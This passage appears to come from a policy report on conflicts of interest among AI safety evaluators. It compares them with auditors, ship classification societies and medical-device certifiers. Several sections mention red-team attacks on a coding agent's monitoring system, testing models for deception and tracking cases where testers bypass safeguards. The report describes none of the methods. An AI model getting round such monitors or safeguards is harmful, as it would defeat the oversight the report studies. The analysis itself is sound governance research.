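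Other studies cast doubt on the finding. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) objected that companies doing unusually well or badly tend to have unusual accruals for ordinary business reasons. After adjusting for performance, they found no systematic evidence that advisory fees had compromised auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked at auditors' warnings instead of accruals. They studied 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 of which had received their first warning from an auditor that they might not survive, and found that auditors with large advisory fees were no less likely to give the warning. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

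Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) later examined whether fees for particular services were linked to restatements, in which a company admits that its published accounts were wrong. They found no consistent link for two services that Congress banned, designing financial systems and internal auditing. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful, but companies that bought miscellaneous other services had more.

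Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) proposed that auditors are swayed by the hope of selling advice next year, which a study of this year's fees would miss. They found signs that, before the ban, audits were worse at companies that went on to buy more advice from their auditors. The pattern disappeared after the ban. This is some of the better evidence for section 201, but American audits changed in many other ways at the same time.

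The oversight board's mid-2000s restrictions on auditors' tax services were narrower and allow a cleaner test, since some companies had to cut what they bought from their auditors far more than others did. Clive Lennox compared the two groups in 2016 and found no sign that audits improved at the companies that cut most.

The measured harm is small or absent in most studies, but the advice could still be harmful. The Korean studies' problems with accruals and offsetting effects apply here too, and companies that buy a lot of advice differ in other ways from those that buy little.

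### Harm to appearance

Investors can see an auditor's fees but not whether its judgement was sound. Francis and Ke (2006) studied how share prices responded when companies reported surprising profits. Once fees became public, prices moved less at companies that paid their auditors high non-audit fees, as if investors trusted those profits less. There was no such difference before disclosure. This apparent loss of trust affected the companies' share prices even if investors were wrong about the audits.

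Regulators can also punish a breach without evidence of a bad audit. In the 1990s the accounting firm now called EY audited the software company PeopleSoft while EY's consultants marketed and installed PeopleSoft's products. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred EY from taking on new listed audit clients for six months and ordered it to give up about $1.7 million. The Commission had not alleged any error in PeopleSoft's accounts.

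The appearance of independence deserves at least as much weight in AI evaluation as in auditing. Accounting researchers could eventually count restatements and bankruptcies, but readers of an AI evaluation have few comparable facts and may have to judge the report largely by who wrote it and what else the developer buys from them.

### Separating the halves of a firm in Britain

In July 2020 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published principles for "operational separation" at the Big Four, to separate auditors from consultants without breaking up the firms. The deadline was June 2024. Each firm's audit practice gets its own board, with a majority of independent members, and its own profit and loss account. Audit partners' pay must depend above all on audit quality. The profits they share may not persistently exceed what the audit practice contributes, so consultants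 cannot keep subsidising them.

Audit quality rose while the firms were making these changes. FRC inspectors judged that no more than limited improvements were needed in 67 percent of the audits they examined at the seven largest firms in 2019–20 and 77 percent in 2022–23. But separation may have had no effect on this rise, since three of the seven firms did not have to separate, all seven were under heavy pressure after a run of corporate failures, and the inspectors do not choose audits at random.

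EY tried to go further by splitting its auditors and consultants into two companies worldwide, but gave up in April 2023 after its American leaders objected. One of the main disputes was over which company would get the tax specialists, since auditors also rely on them. Separating AI evaluation from consulting would raise the same problem, because both need people who understand how to monitor an AI agent.

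### Evaluators with something else to sell

Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, is the clearest example of an evaluator with a second line of business. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It took money from investors and set up a separate product team to build safety tools, beginning with monitoring for AI agents. It planned to offer them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so some of the likeliest customers are developers whose models Apollo tests.

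Two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) had set out its conflict rules. Apollo says it generally asks for market-rate pay from the parties it works for and refuses pay that depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of evaluations of that developer. These rules are sensible, and the ban on contingent pay matches the accountants' code. But a developer that buys a monitoring tool is not making a grant or investment, and the published rules do not mention testing a safeguard that Apollo helped to build.

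This question already arises in AI evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, in September 2026 Apollo looked for weaknesses in a system that monitors OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by attacking it, and is now helping OpenAI reduce those it found. If Apollo tests the repaired system, it will partly be judging its own advice. Apollo also sells its own monitor for coding agents, Watcher, which could bias it in the other direction, since a harsh report on a developer's monitor could help sell a rival one. Nothing suggests that either interest has affected Apollo's findings, but a reader would want to know about both.

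Other evaluators sell different products. Gray Swan tests models' resistance to attack and also sells a filter that blocks such attacks. Anthropic reported results from one of Gray Swan's tests when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Scale AI ranks models on public leaderboards and supplies developers with training data. The US government's AI safety institute chose Scale as an outside evaluator in February 2025. That June, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale, a stake that would prevent an accounting firm from auditing the client that held it.

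METR, the main contrast, is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot remove. But METR also developed an early approach to tying a developer's safeguards to its models' measured abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. When METR reviews a developer's safety reports, it may therefore be judging a version of its own idea. This is a much weaker tie than designing a system for one client, but it means that taking no fees does not entirely remove self-review.

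### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better but does not yet exist.

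The two companies already had close business ties. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity product that the two companies launched together.

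Anthropic has since written, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. On fees alone, Accenture easily meets this standard. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in equal annual instalments, each would be less than a third of one percent of that. Payments that small are unlikely to sway an evaluator, which gives Accenture a real advantage over a laboratory with three clients.

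The sales alliance is the larger concern. Accenture earns money when its customers adopt Claude, so it could lose revenue from them, not just from Anthropic, if it reports that Claude's safeguards do not work. The accountants' code treats joint products with an audit client and agreements to market the client's goods as close business relationships, and forbids them unless they are insignificant to both sides. The alliance also resembles EY's arrangement with PeopleSoft. Having Faculty lead the work helps only if its staff's pay and promotion do not depend on Claude sales elsewhere in Accenture.

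Anthropic chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which most small evaluators lack. But the choice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own independence test. Kalkar and colleagues warn that if evaluation on developers' terms becomes normal, it will mainly serve developers.

No general rule forbids any of this. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but it does not define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO*. Desai singles out evaluators that helped design the controls they review, and wants evaluators to disclose commercial relationships before work begins. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules.

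### The case for letting evaluators sell

People who build safeguards often know best how they fail. Apollo's monitoring team has a research half and a product half. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a loop in which the team turns monitors into products, improves them with feedback from real use, and publishes findings that developers can apply to their own systems. A group that only ran tests would learn how safeguards fail more slowly. It would also be perverse to forbid an evaluator from explaining how to fix a flaw it has just found.

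Staff are also expensive, because evaluators compete for researchers with developers that can pay far more. Apollo Research argues that a non-profit would struggle to meet demand for its work at scale. Suppose an evaluator spends $8 million a year on testing, earns $6 million from it and covers the rest with profits from a monitoring tool. If a law made it give up the tool, it would have to raise its testing fees by a third, find a donor or cut its testing budget by a quarter. The British rule against persistent subsidies would cause the same problem.

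Both arguments support advice in general more strongly than advice to the developer under evaluation. An evaluator that sells monitors to banks can learn how monitors fail. It can also explain a weakness to a developer and test the repair without designing it.

| Rule | What it removes | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on selling safety products or advice | Self-review, and the hope of future sales to any developer | Testing alone has to pay for scarce staff |
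| Ban for each developer under evaluation | Self-review and current sales to that developer | A few developers make up much of the market, so each sale could cost a testing client |
| Separate legal entities | Some pressure from sales staff, if pay and management are also separate | Both companies may have the same owners, who want both to do well |
| Cooling-off period | Evaluation of recent advice, and quick sales after a report | A fixed period may end while the safeguard is still in use |

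A ban applied separately to each developer is the best starting point, but it would still let an evaluator sell its monitor to one developer and test that developer's closest rival. The evaluator would then have a reason to be hard on the rival, and disclosure would at least let readers take this into account. The ban should cover free advice as well as paid, since an evaluator that advises for free can still end up reviewing its own work. It should also cover sales alliances such as Accenture's.

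The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for people should also apply to the services an evaluator sells to developers, both before and after an evaluation. European law already bars a firm that designed a listed company's financial controls from auditing it in the following financial year. A fixed year could suit AI poorly, because a developer may replace a safeguard sooner or keep using it for longer. It would make more sense to bar an evaluator from judging a safeguard it designed for as long as the developer uses it. After a critical report, the evaluator should also wait perhaps a year before selling that developer a remedy, so that it has less reason to exaggerate the problem or to play it down in the hope of a contract.

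## Ship classification societies: inspectors paid by the shipowner

Shipowners still choose and pay the private classification societies that certify their ships. The societies have agreed on rules that make it harder for an owner to avoid unfinished repairs by switching to another society, and governments send their own officials aboard to check the results.

### What the societies do

A classification society writes technical rules for ships' hulls, engines and steering, and checks whether ships meet them. A ship that meets the rules is "in class". The society's engineers review the ship's plans, visit the shipyard during construction, and survey the ship on a five-year cycle for the rest of its working life. They make a general inspection every year, a closer one about halfway through the cycle, and a "special survey" at the end, which can take several weeks and includes ultrasonic measurements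 of the steel's remaining thickness.

Surveyors inspect only a sample of a ship's parts. *Classification societies* (2022), a guide from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), says that an annual survey isn't expected to cover the whole ship and that owners must report damage between surveys. It also warns that a class certificate is not a warranty that the ship is safe or seaworthy.

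The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, has to certify that the ship meets international conventions on safety and pollution. Many flag states delegate this work to classification societies, and the society that classes the ship usually does it. Its surveyors typically do both jobs on the same visit, acting at once for a government and for the shipowner who pays them.

Ship classification began in 1760, when underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to grade the ships they were asked to insure. They wanted accurate grades because they had to pay when a ship was lost. Insurers, charterers, cargo owners and buyers of second-hand ships still rely on class certificates before they commit money, and a ship without valid statutory papers can be detained in port. Owners therefore need an inspector, but they can choose from more than 50 organisations that offer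 some form of classification, though members of the International Association of Classification Societies class over 90 percent of the world's trading tonnage.

### Class hopping

An owner facing an expensive repair may look for a society that will not require it. The industry calls this class hopping, and it resembles opinion shopping in company audits. Four societies had classed the tanker Erika at different times before it sank in 1999. After the sinking, *Others sink in Erika's wake*, published in Liability Risk and Insurance, reported complaints that class hopping was too easy.

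Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, used six years of port inspections of 7,500 vessels. They found that ships were more likely to change society or flag if they were in relatively bad condition or had switched before. This fits the suspicion that owners switch to avoid scrutiny, but a ship in bad condition may also move because its old society has expelled it. The study did not test whether a switch predicts a later detention, which would be more useful to an inspector deciding which ships to board.

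Switching societies sometimes helps. ITIC's *Classification societies wire 2024* (2024), from an insurer of maritime professionals, describes a ship that stayed with one society from its construction until 2015. Its new society took four years to find that the construction broke international safety rules.

### Changing society, step by step

IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets out what its members must do when a ship moves. The association revised the procedure again in November 2024, but the 2021 version shows how it works:

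1. The owner applies to the new society and authorises it to obtain the ship's status from the old one. The new society must notify the old one within two working days.
2. The old society has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and "conditions of class", meaning repairs or checks that the ship must complete by a set date. It must also warn of any recent survey whose report has not yet arrived.
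3. Someone has to clear everything overdue before the new society issues even an interim certificate. If the ship is under 15 years old, the new society may do this. If it is older, the old society must.
4. The new society carries out its own entry survey. Lloyd's Register, one of the oldest societies, requires a full special survey, including dry-docking, for ships of 20 years or more.
5. The flag state gets three working days to give further instructions.
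6. Conditions that are not yet due keep their original deadlines, and the new society records them in the ship's papers.
7. The old society makes its survey records available within a month. The new one later reports back on what it did about each condition, and the old one files the transfer in a shared database.

The 15-year rule is the cleverest part because it stops the owner of an old ship from escaping an overdue repair by finding a surveyor who thinks it unnecessary. The surveyor who ordered the repair has to be satisfied first. Step 2 has a gap, however. If the previous society does not answer within three working days, the new one may rely on the status information that the owner supplies.

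The procedure binds only societies under the association's common quality scheme, so an owner can still switch to one outside it. In its *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters*, IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, asks flag states to apply the same principle to every organisation they authorise.

IACS's quality scheme dates from 1991 and is based on international standards for quality management and inspection bodies, together with the UN agency's code for organisations that work for flag states. Members must comply to stay in IACS, which publishes their certificates. Losing membership would hurt a society, because the London insurance market's standard cargo clause gives ordinary terms to ships classed by members. But in the best-known removal, IACS withdrew the Russian register's membership in March 2022 because of sanctions, not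 bad surveys. RINA, the Italian society that had certified the Erika, remained a member.

### The Erika

The Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke up in a storm in the Bay of Biscay. It was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and the spill fouled several hundred kilometres of French coast. Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion inside the No. 2 ballast tanks. According to ITIC, they concluded that the corrosion went well beyond what a classification society should accept, and that RINA should have been able to detect it in its surveys that year.

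Like RINA, the oil company Total, which had chartered the Erika, missed the warning signs, even though it ran its own "vetting" checks on tankers and had strong reason to avoid a spill. According to a summary of the case in the CMI Database, the French courts found that a proper check would have shown that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms.

In September 2012 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the criminal convictions of RINA and Total for pollution and left RINA liable to the victims. It also overturned a lower court's ruling that had protected Total from civil claims. The damages came to €203.8 million, including €165.4 million for material damage and €4.3 million for harm to nature itself, according to IOPC Funds (2019), the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of oil spills. RINA's criminal fine was only €175,000, so the civil claims were a much larger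 threat.

### The Prestige

The tanker Prestige sank off north-western Spain in November 2002. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed it for all of its 26 years, so there was no class hopping. Spain sought more than $1 billion from ABS and lost. *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the appeal ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes in unusual detail how a large inspector works.

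The last special survey took place in China in the spring of 2001, with no more than one surveyor present at a time. ABS headquarters renewed the certificate for five years the day after it received summaries from its Hong Kong office, before it had the full report on steel thickness. At the last annual survey, in May 2002, nobody inspected the tank where the failure later began. Seven months earlier, after another tanker nearly broke up, ABS had concluded that surveyors should inspect this type of tank every year on older ships, but had not yet put the change into effect.

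In February 2000, after the Erika sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies jointly tighten their rules, for instance by sending two surveyors to major surveys of older ships. The other societies rejected some of the proposals and weakened or delayed others, and ABS did not go ahead alone. The court did not examine why, but a society that becomes stricter alone gives owners a reason to leave. Competing inspectors therefore need a common minimum standard, even when each would like to do better.

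ABS also had an advisory subsidiary, which sold computer modelling that predicted where a hull would weaken. The owner of the Prestige never bought the service, but the subsidiary had modelled two other tankers built to essentially the same plans. ABS did not pass those results to the surveyors examining the Prestige. It explained that fatigue depends on a ship's cargo, routes and waters, so results for one ship may not hold for another.

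Spain conceded that ordinary negligence was not enough and argued that ABS had been reckless. The court held that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness, and left open whether a classification society owes coastal states any duty.

The French government sued ABS in 2010, and the oil pollution fund followed in 2012. ABS claimed sovereign immunity, arguing that its work was closely tied to certifying ships for the Bahamas. In April 2019 the Cour de cassation ruled that immunity did not cover classification work. But in February 2025 a court in Bordeaux dismissed the fund's claim because it came more than six years after the accident, as Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* explains. The same ruling dismissed the French state's claim, and both have appealed, according to IOPC Funds (2025). More than two decades after the spill, no court has ordered ABS to pay compensation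 for it.

### The ship that sailed with temporary welds

English law has been even more favorable to the societies. In February 1986 the Nicholas H, a bulk carrier carrying lead and zinc, anchored off Puerto Rico with cracks in its hull. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai called for permanent repairs, which would have meant going into dry dock. The owner objected, and the surveyor let the ship sail with temporary welds. The welds failed, and the ship sank within days with about $6 million of cargo.

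The law capped the shipowner's liability, so the cargo owners sued the classification society for the rest of their loss. In *Marc Rich & Co v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords ruled by four to one that the society owed them no duty of care, even if its surveyor had been careless. The majority thought such a duty would upset the international rules that divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners, would add another layer of insurance, and might make societies too defensive to do their work well.

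The penalty *F* in the earlier inequality depends heavily, for a classification society, on where the ship sinks and where the victims sue. It reached nine figures for RINA in France, while ABS has so far had only legal costs. The inspector won the Nicholas H case, even though it is the clearest example in any of these industries of an inspector giving way to a client.

In Europe, classification societies are no longer automatically immune from lawsuits over work they do for flag states. In 2006 the ferry Al-Salam Boccaccio 98 sank in the Red Sea and more than 1,000 people died. RINA, the society that had certified the ship for Panama, claimed immunity, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the victims could sue in Italy, as Agence Europe reported.

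### Europe inspects the inspectors

Regulation 391/2009 tightened the European Union's control of the societies. Member states may delegate statutory surveys only to societies that the European Commission has recognised. The Commission reassesses each one at least every two years, with inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency visiting offices and ships. The Commission can fine a society up to 5 percent of its average annual turnover from the relevant work and withdraw recognition after repeated and serious failures.

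To protect independence, the regulation also bars shipowners and shipbuilders from controlling a recognised society, and it bars a society from depending substantially on a single company for its revenue. A society also cannot use a confidentiality clause to keep relevant information from the Commission, a rule that would be worth copying for AI evaluators.

A large society can easily meet the dependence rule. ABS classes thousands of ships, so losing one owner rarely matters much. AI evaluators have only a handful of possible clients, which is probably the biggest difference between them and ship surveyors.

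### Ranking societies by their results

Coastal states suffer from bad surveys but have no contract with anyone involved. They protect themselves through port state control, in which officials board foreign ships in port and detain unsafe ones. Europe's maritime authorities and Canada's coordinate this work under an agreement called the Paris MoU. They carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 4.18 percent of them, up from 4.03 percent in 2024, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

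The report also ranks the societies by their detentions over three years. It counts only detentions for serious defects that inspectors trace to the society's own work, and compares the number with an allowance of 2 percent of inspections.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions traced to the society | Share | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
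| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

Eleven entries ranked high, 18 medium and 3 low, one of them a catch-all for unlisted societies. The societies that classed the Prestige and the Erika both ranked high. Even so, the Paris MoU noted a measurable decline in the quality of some societies, because inspectors were tracing more serious defects to them than before.

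The ranking does not adjust for differences between fleets, so a society with old ships and poor owners will look worse than one with new ships, even if its surveyors are equally strict. Small societies are hard to judge because they have few inspections. Intermaritime Certification Services reached the top group with no detentions in 78 inspections, but a society with exactly the permitted detention rate of 2 percent would have a 21 percent chance of the same record (0.98⁷⁸).

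IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* notes that the new ranking results count towards each ship's risk profile from 1 July 2026. Port authorities use this profile to decide which ships to inspect, so an owner who picks a badly ranked society can expect more inspections. That gives even careless owners some reason to prefer a strict inspector, an incentive that AI developers do not yet have.

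### A handover rule for AI evaluators

Much of the transfer procedure would work for AI. A new evaluator would have to obtain the previous evaluator's unresolved findings. It could issue a favourable report only if each problem had been fixed by the developer or was listed in the report with a deadline. For the most serious findings, the previous evaluator would have to confirm the fix, as the previous society does for ships over 15 years old.

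AI evaluators would need to receive records in less than a month, because developers release new models so often. A ship keeps its hull when it changes classification society, but a developer can retire a model that has an unresolved weakness and release a successor that shares it. Open findings should therefore pass to the successor, and to any safeguard the two models share, until someone shows that the problem is gone.

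The event that triggers the transfer of records is harder to adapt to AI evaluation. A shipowner who leaves one society normally has to join another, which then asks for the records. A developer can stop inviting an evaluator without replacing it, in which case no one requests the records. The departing evaluator should therefore have to file its open findings with a regulator whenever an engagement ends, whether or not another evaluator takes over.

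A public register of changes would cost little. Equasis, a free database funded by maritime authorities, already lets anyone look up a ship's classification societies and its port inspection record. An AI version could list who tested each model, when each engagement began and ended, and whether any serious findings were still open, without describing the findings. A single change of evaluator proves nothing, but the register would show repeated changes. In Cariou and Wolff's data, ships that had changed societies before were more likely to change again, and a developer that changed evaluators after every critical report would be easy to spot.

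Outcome data would take longer to collect. An obvious measure is how often released models turn out to have a serious danger that the evaluator missed. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and one evaluator tests all 30. If it misses something serious in 2 percent of models, it has about a 5 percent chance of a clean record after five years. Before then, a ranking could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect evaluator, and most evaluators test far fewer models.

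Shipping avoids this problem by counting defects instead of shipwrecks. A regulator of AI evaluators could likewise count small failures that are easy to verify, such as when an evaluator reports that a safeguard works and a second tester bypasses it within a month of the model's release. The regulator would have to adjust for how hard each model is to evaluate, or evaluators would avoid the most dangerous models to protect their scores.

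### No port, and few buyers who insist

All of these measures work in shipping because a ship needs its certificates. Without classification, an owner struggles to find insurance and cargo, and without valid statutory certificates a ship may not be allowed to leave port. In most places an AI developer needs no such certificates, and no authority routinely re-examines released models and holds back those that fail. An evaluator would therefore put much less pressure on a developer by withholding a certificate.

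Large customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to deal with untested models, but they would mostly ask about risks they bear themselves. Lloyd's underwriters cared about rotten hulls because they paid when a ship sank. A bank that buys an AI system will want to know whether it leaks client data or makes costly mistakes. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, since most of the victims would be other people. The bank is then like a cargo owner, with the public in Spain's position. Coastal states could not rely on cargo owners either, and built their own inspectorates.

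Port inspection misses some substandard ships because they pass along European coasts without calling at a port, which the Paris MoU now describes as a growing problem. Officials are also finding more false flags and fraudulent certificates. Similarly, a rule that keeps untested models out of one country's market would not cover a model that people download from somewhere else.

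## PIP breast implants: liability for careless certification

French courts held the classification society RINA liable after the Erika sank. They have also held TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, liable over breast implants filled with industrial silicone, while German courts have dismissed every claim about the same implants. The French and German implant lawsuits show what victims have to prove against a careless certifier and how hard it is for a certifier to predict what a court will expect.

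### The gel that the certifier missed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants worldwide. Its approved design used a medical silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier. In October 2002 PIP began filling many implants with an unapproved industrial gel. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that about 300,000 women were affected, in as many as 65 countries.

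Before selling a risky medical device across the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private company designated by a member state. No central EU agency approves devices. Under the 1993 directive that applied to PIP, a manufacturer could choose any notified body designated for its kind of product, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland.

For high-risk implants certified this way, the notified body's job had three stages:

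1. It audited the manufacturer's quality system, meaning the written procedures for designing, making and checking the product, and visited the factory.
2. It examined a file describing the design of the product.
3. It came back periodically to check that the manufacturer was following the approved procedures. It could arrive unannounced and order tests, but the directive did not say when it should.

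TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard an audit was coming. Inspectors from the French health products agency found the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

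The French criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland too, so the claims against the certifier concern carelessness rather than collusion. Victims had few other sources of compensation, because PIP was bankrupt and its insurance was capped at €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, or about €10 for each woman.

### A duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

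The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it did have to be alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could remain in force. The court held that certification exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can sue. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the court held that this did not by itself give patients a right to compensation.

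The ruling does not define how strong the evidence must be or how hard a certifier must look for it. If a certifier's duty begins only when it finds a warning sign, it can have an incentive to read few records, because it will then find few signs. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment raised more questions than it answered.

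### Opposite results in Germany and France

The German Federal Court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the court accepted that a notified body can owe damages to patients if it breaches its duties. Claimants still had to prove a breach, and none succeeded. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts had decided in the company's favour more than 240 times, that the last German claim had failed, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

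In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in November 2013 and awarded each claimant €3,000. The Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. By then a second, larger group of women had sued. In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. It admitted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205. The Paris Court of Appeal (2021), which had taken over the first case, also found the company liable in May.

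The Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the finding of carelessness two years later, pointing to a gap between PIP's gel purchases and its implant production. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that required it. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but kept its records of the approved gel, so anyone who compared purchases with production could have seen the gap. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. The court agreed that the gap was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

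TÜV Rheinland objected that this comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, work out how much each implant needed, and allow for stocks. It argued that only a suspicion could justify so much work, and that it had no grounds for suspicion because, until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers'. This argument would be fairly strong if purchases had only been low, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel.

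The German and French courts disagreed partly about the facts. In Schmitt's case, the German courts described a certifier that had never inspected business records. The French courts described one whose auditors had gone through the purchasing department and missed the evidence there. The certifier did less on the German account, but it is also less likely to be liable on that account if its duty to investigate arises only once it has evidence of a problem.

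The French claims are still hard to resolve. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation quashed the compensation part of the Aix ruling because the lower court had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began. It also annulled the Paris court's time limit on the certifier's liability and a Versailles ruling against more than 200 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. All these cases went to an appeal court in Lyon, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the parties can appeal that court's judgments too. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, that the certifier could be liable.

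Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes awards to 13 women that averaged €16,555. If all 13,456 claimants admitted in Aix received that much, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €223 million in total, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on only 13 women's awards. The company could probably pay, since its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) gives its yearly revenue as €2.98 billion.

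### Fewer certifiers, longer queues

European governments tightened oversight of notified bodies before the courts had settled the question of liability. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies audit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. The same year the EU introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority when it examines a notified body. A certificate from any notified body is valid across the EU, so before this change one lax national authority could give a weak certifier access to the whole market.

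Regulation 2017/745, which took full effect in May 2021, made the rules stricter and binding. Every notified body had to apply for designation again, show that it had enough qualified staff of its own, and undergo a joint assessment. It must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of the product. For the highest-risk devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material bought match the number of devices made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. Lead auditors generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

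Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, but they may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. They must also disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another notified body refused. These rules work much like the transfer rules for ships.

Many notified bodies left or failed to qualify. Their number for medical devices fell from roughly 80 before the reforms to fewer than 60 by 2017, and only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications for new certificates, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The number of notified bodies had recovered to around 50 by 2025.

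Stricter designation only partly caused the shortage, because the regulation also required more clinical evidence from manufacturers, which made each review longer. But the EU had set a deadline for every device to get a new certificate before it knew how many certifiers would qualify. A legislature that requires AI evaluations could avoid that mistake by approving evaluators first and applying the requirement to developers only once there are enough evaluators.

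### The rating agencies refuse

Inspectors can also respond to liability by refusing to endorse anything publicly. American law lets investors sue an expert over a misleading opinion in a company's offering documents, unless the expert can show that it investigated reasonably. The expert must consent before its opinion can appear there. An SEC rule had long exempted credit rating agencies, but the Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption in July 2010.

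The large rating agencies immediately refused to let issuers include their ratings. But another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as car loans, to disclose the ratings in public offerings if the sale depended on them. These issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, so new public offerings stalled.

On 22 July, the day after the president signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's lending arm in a letter that they would not recommend action against issuers that omitted the ratings. The letter was due to expire after six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. The agencies therefore kept rating these bonds without accepting the new liability.

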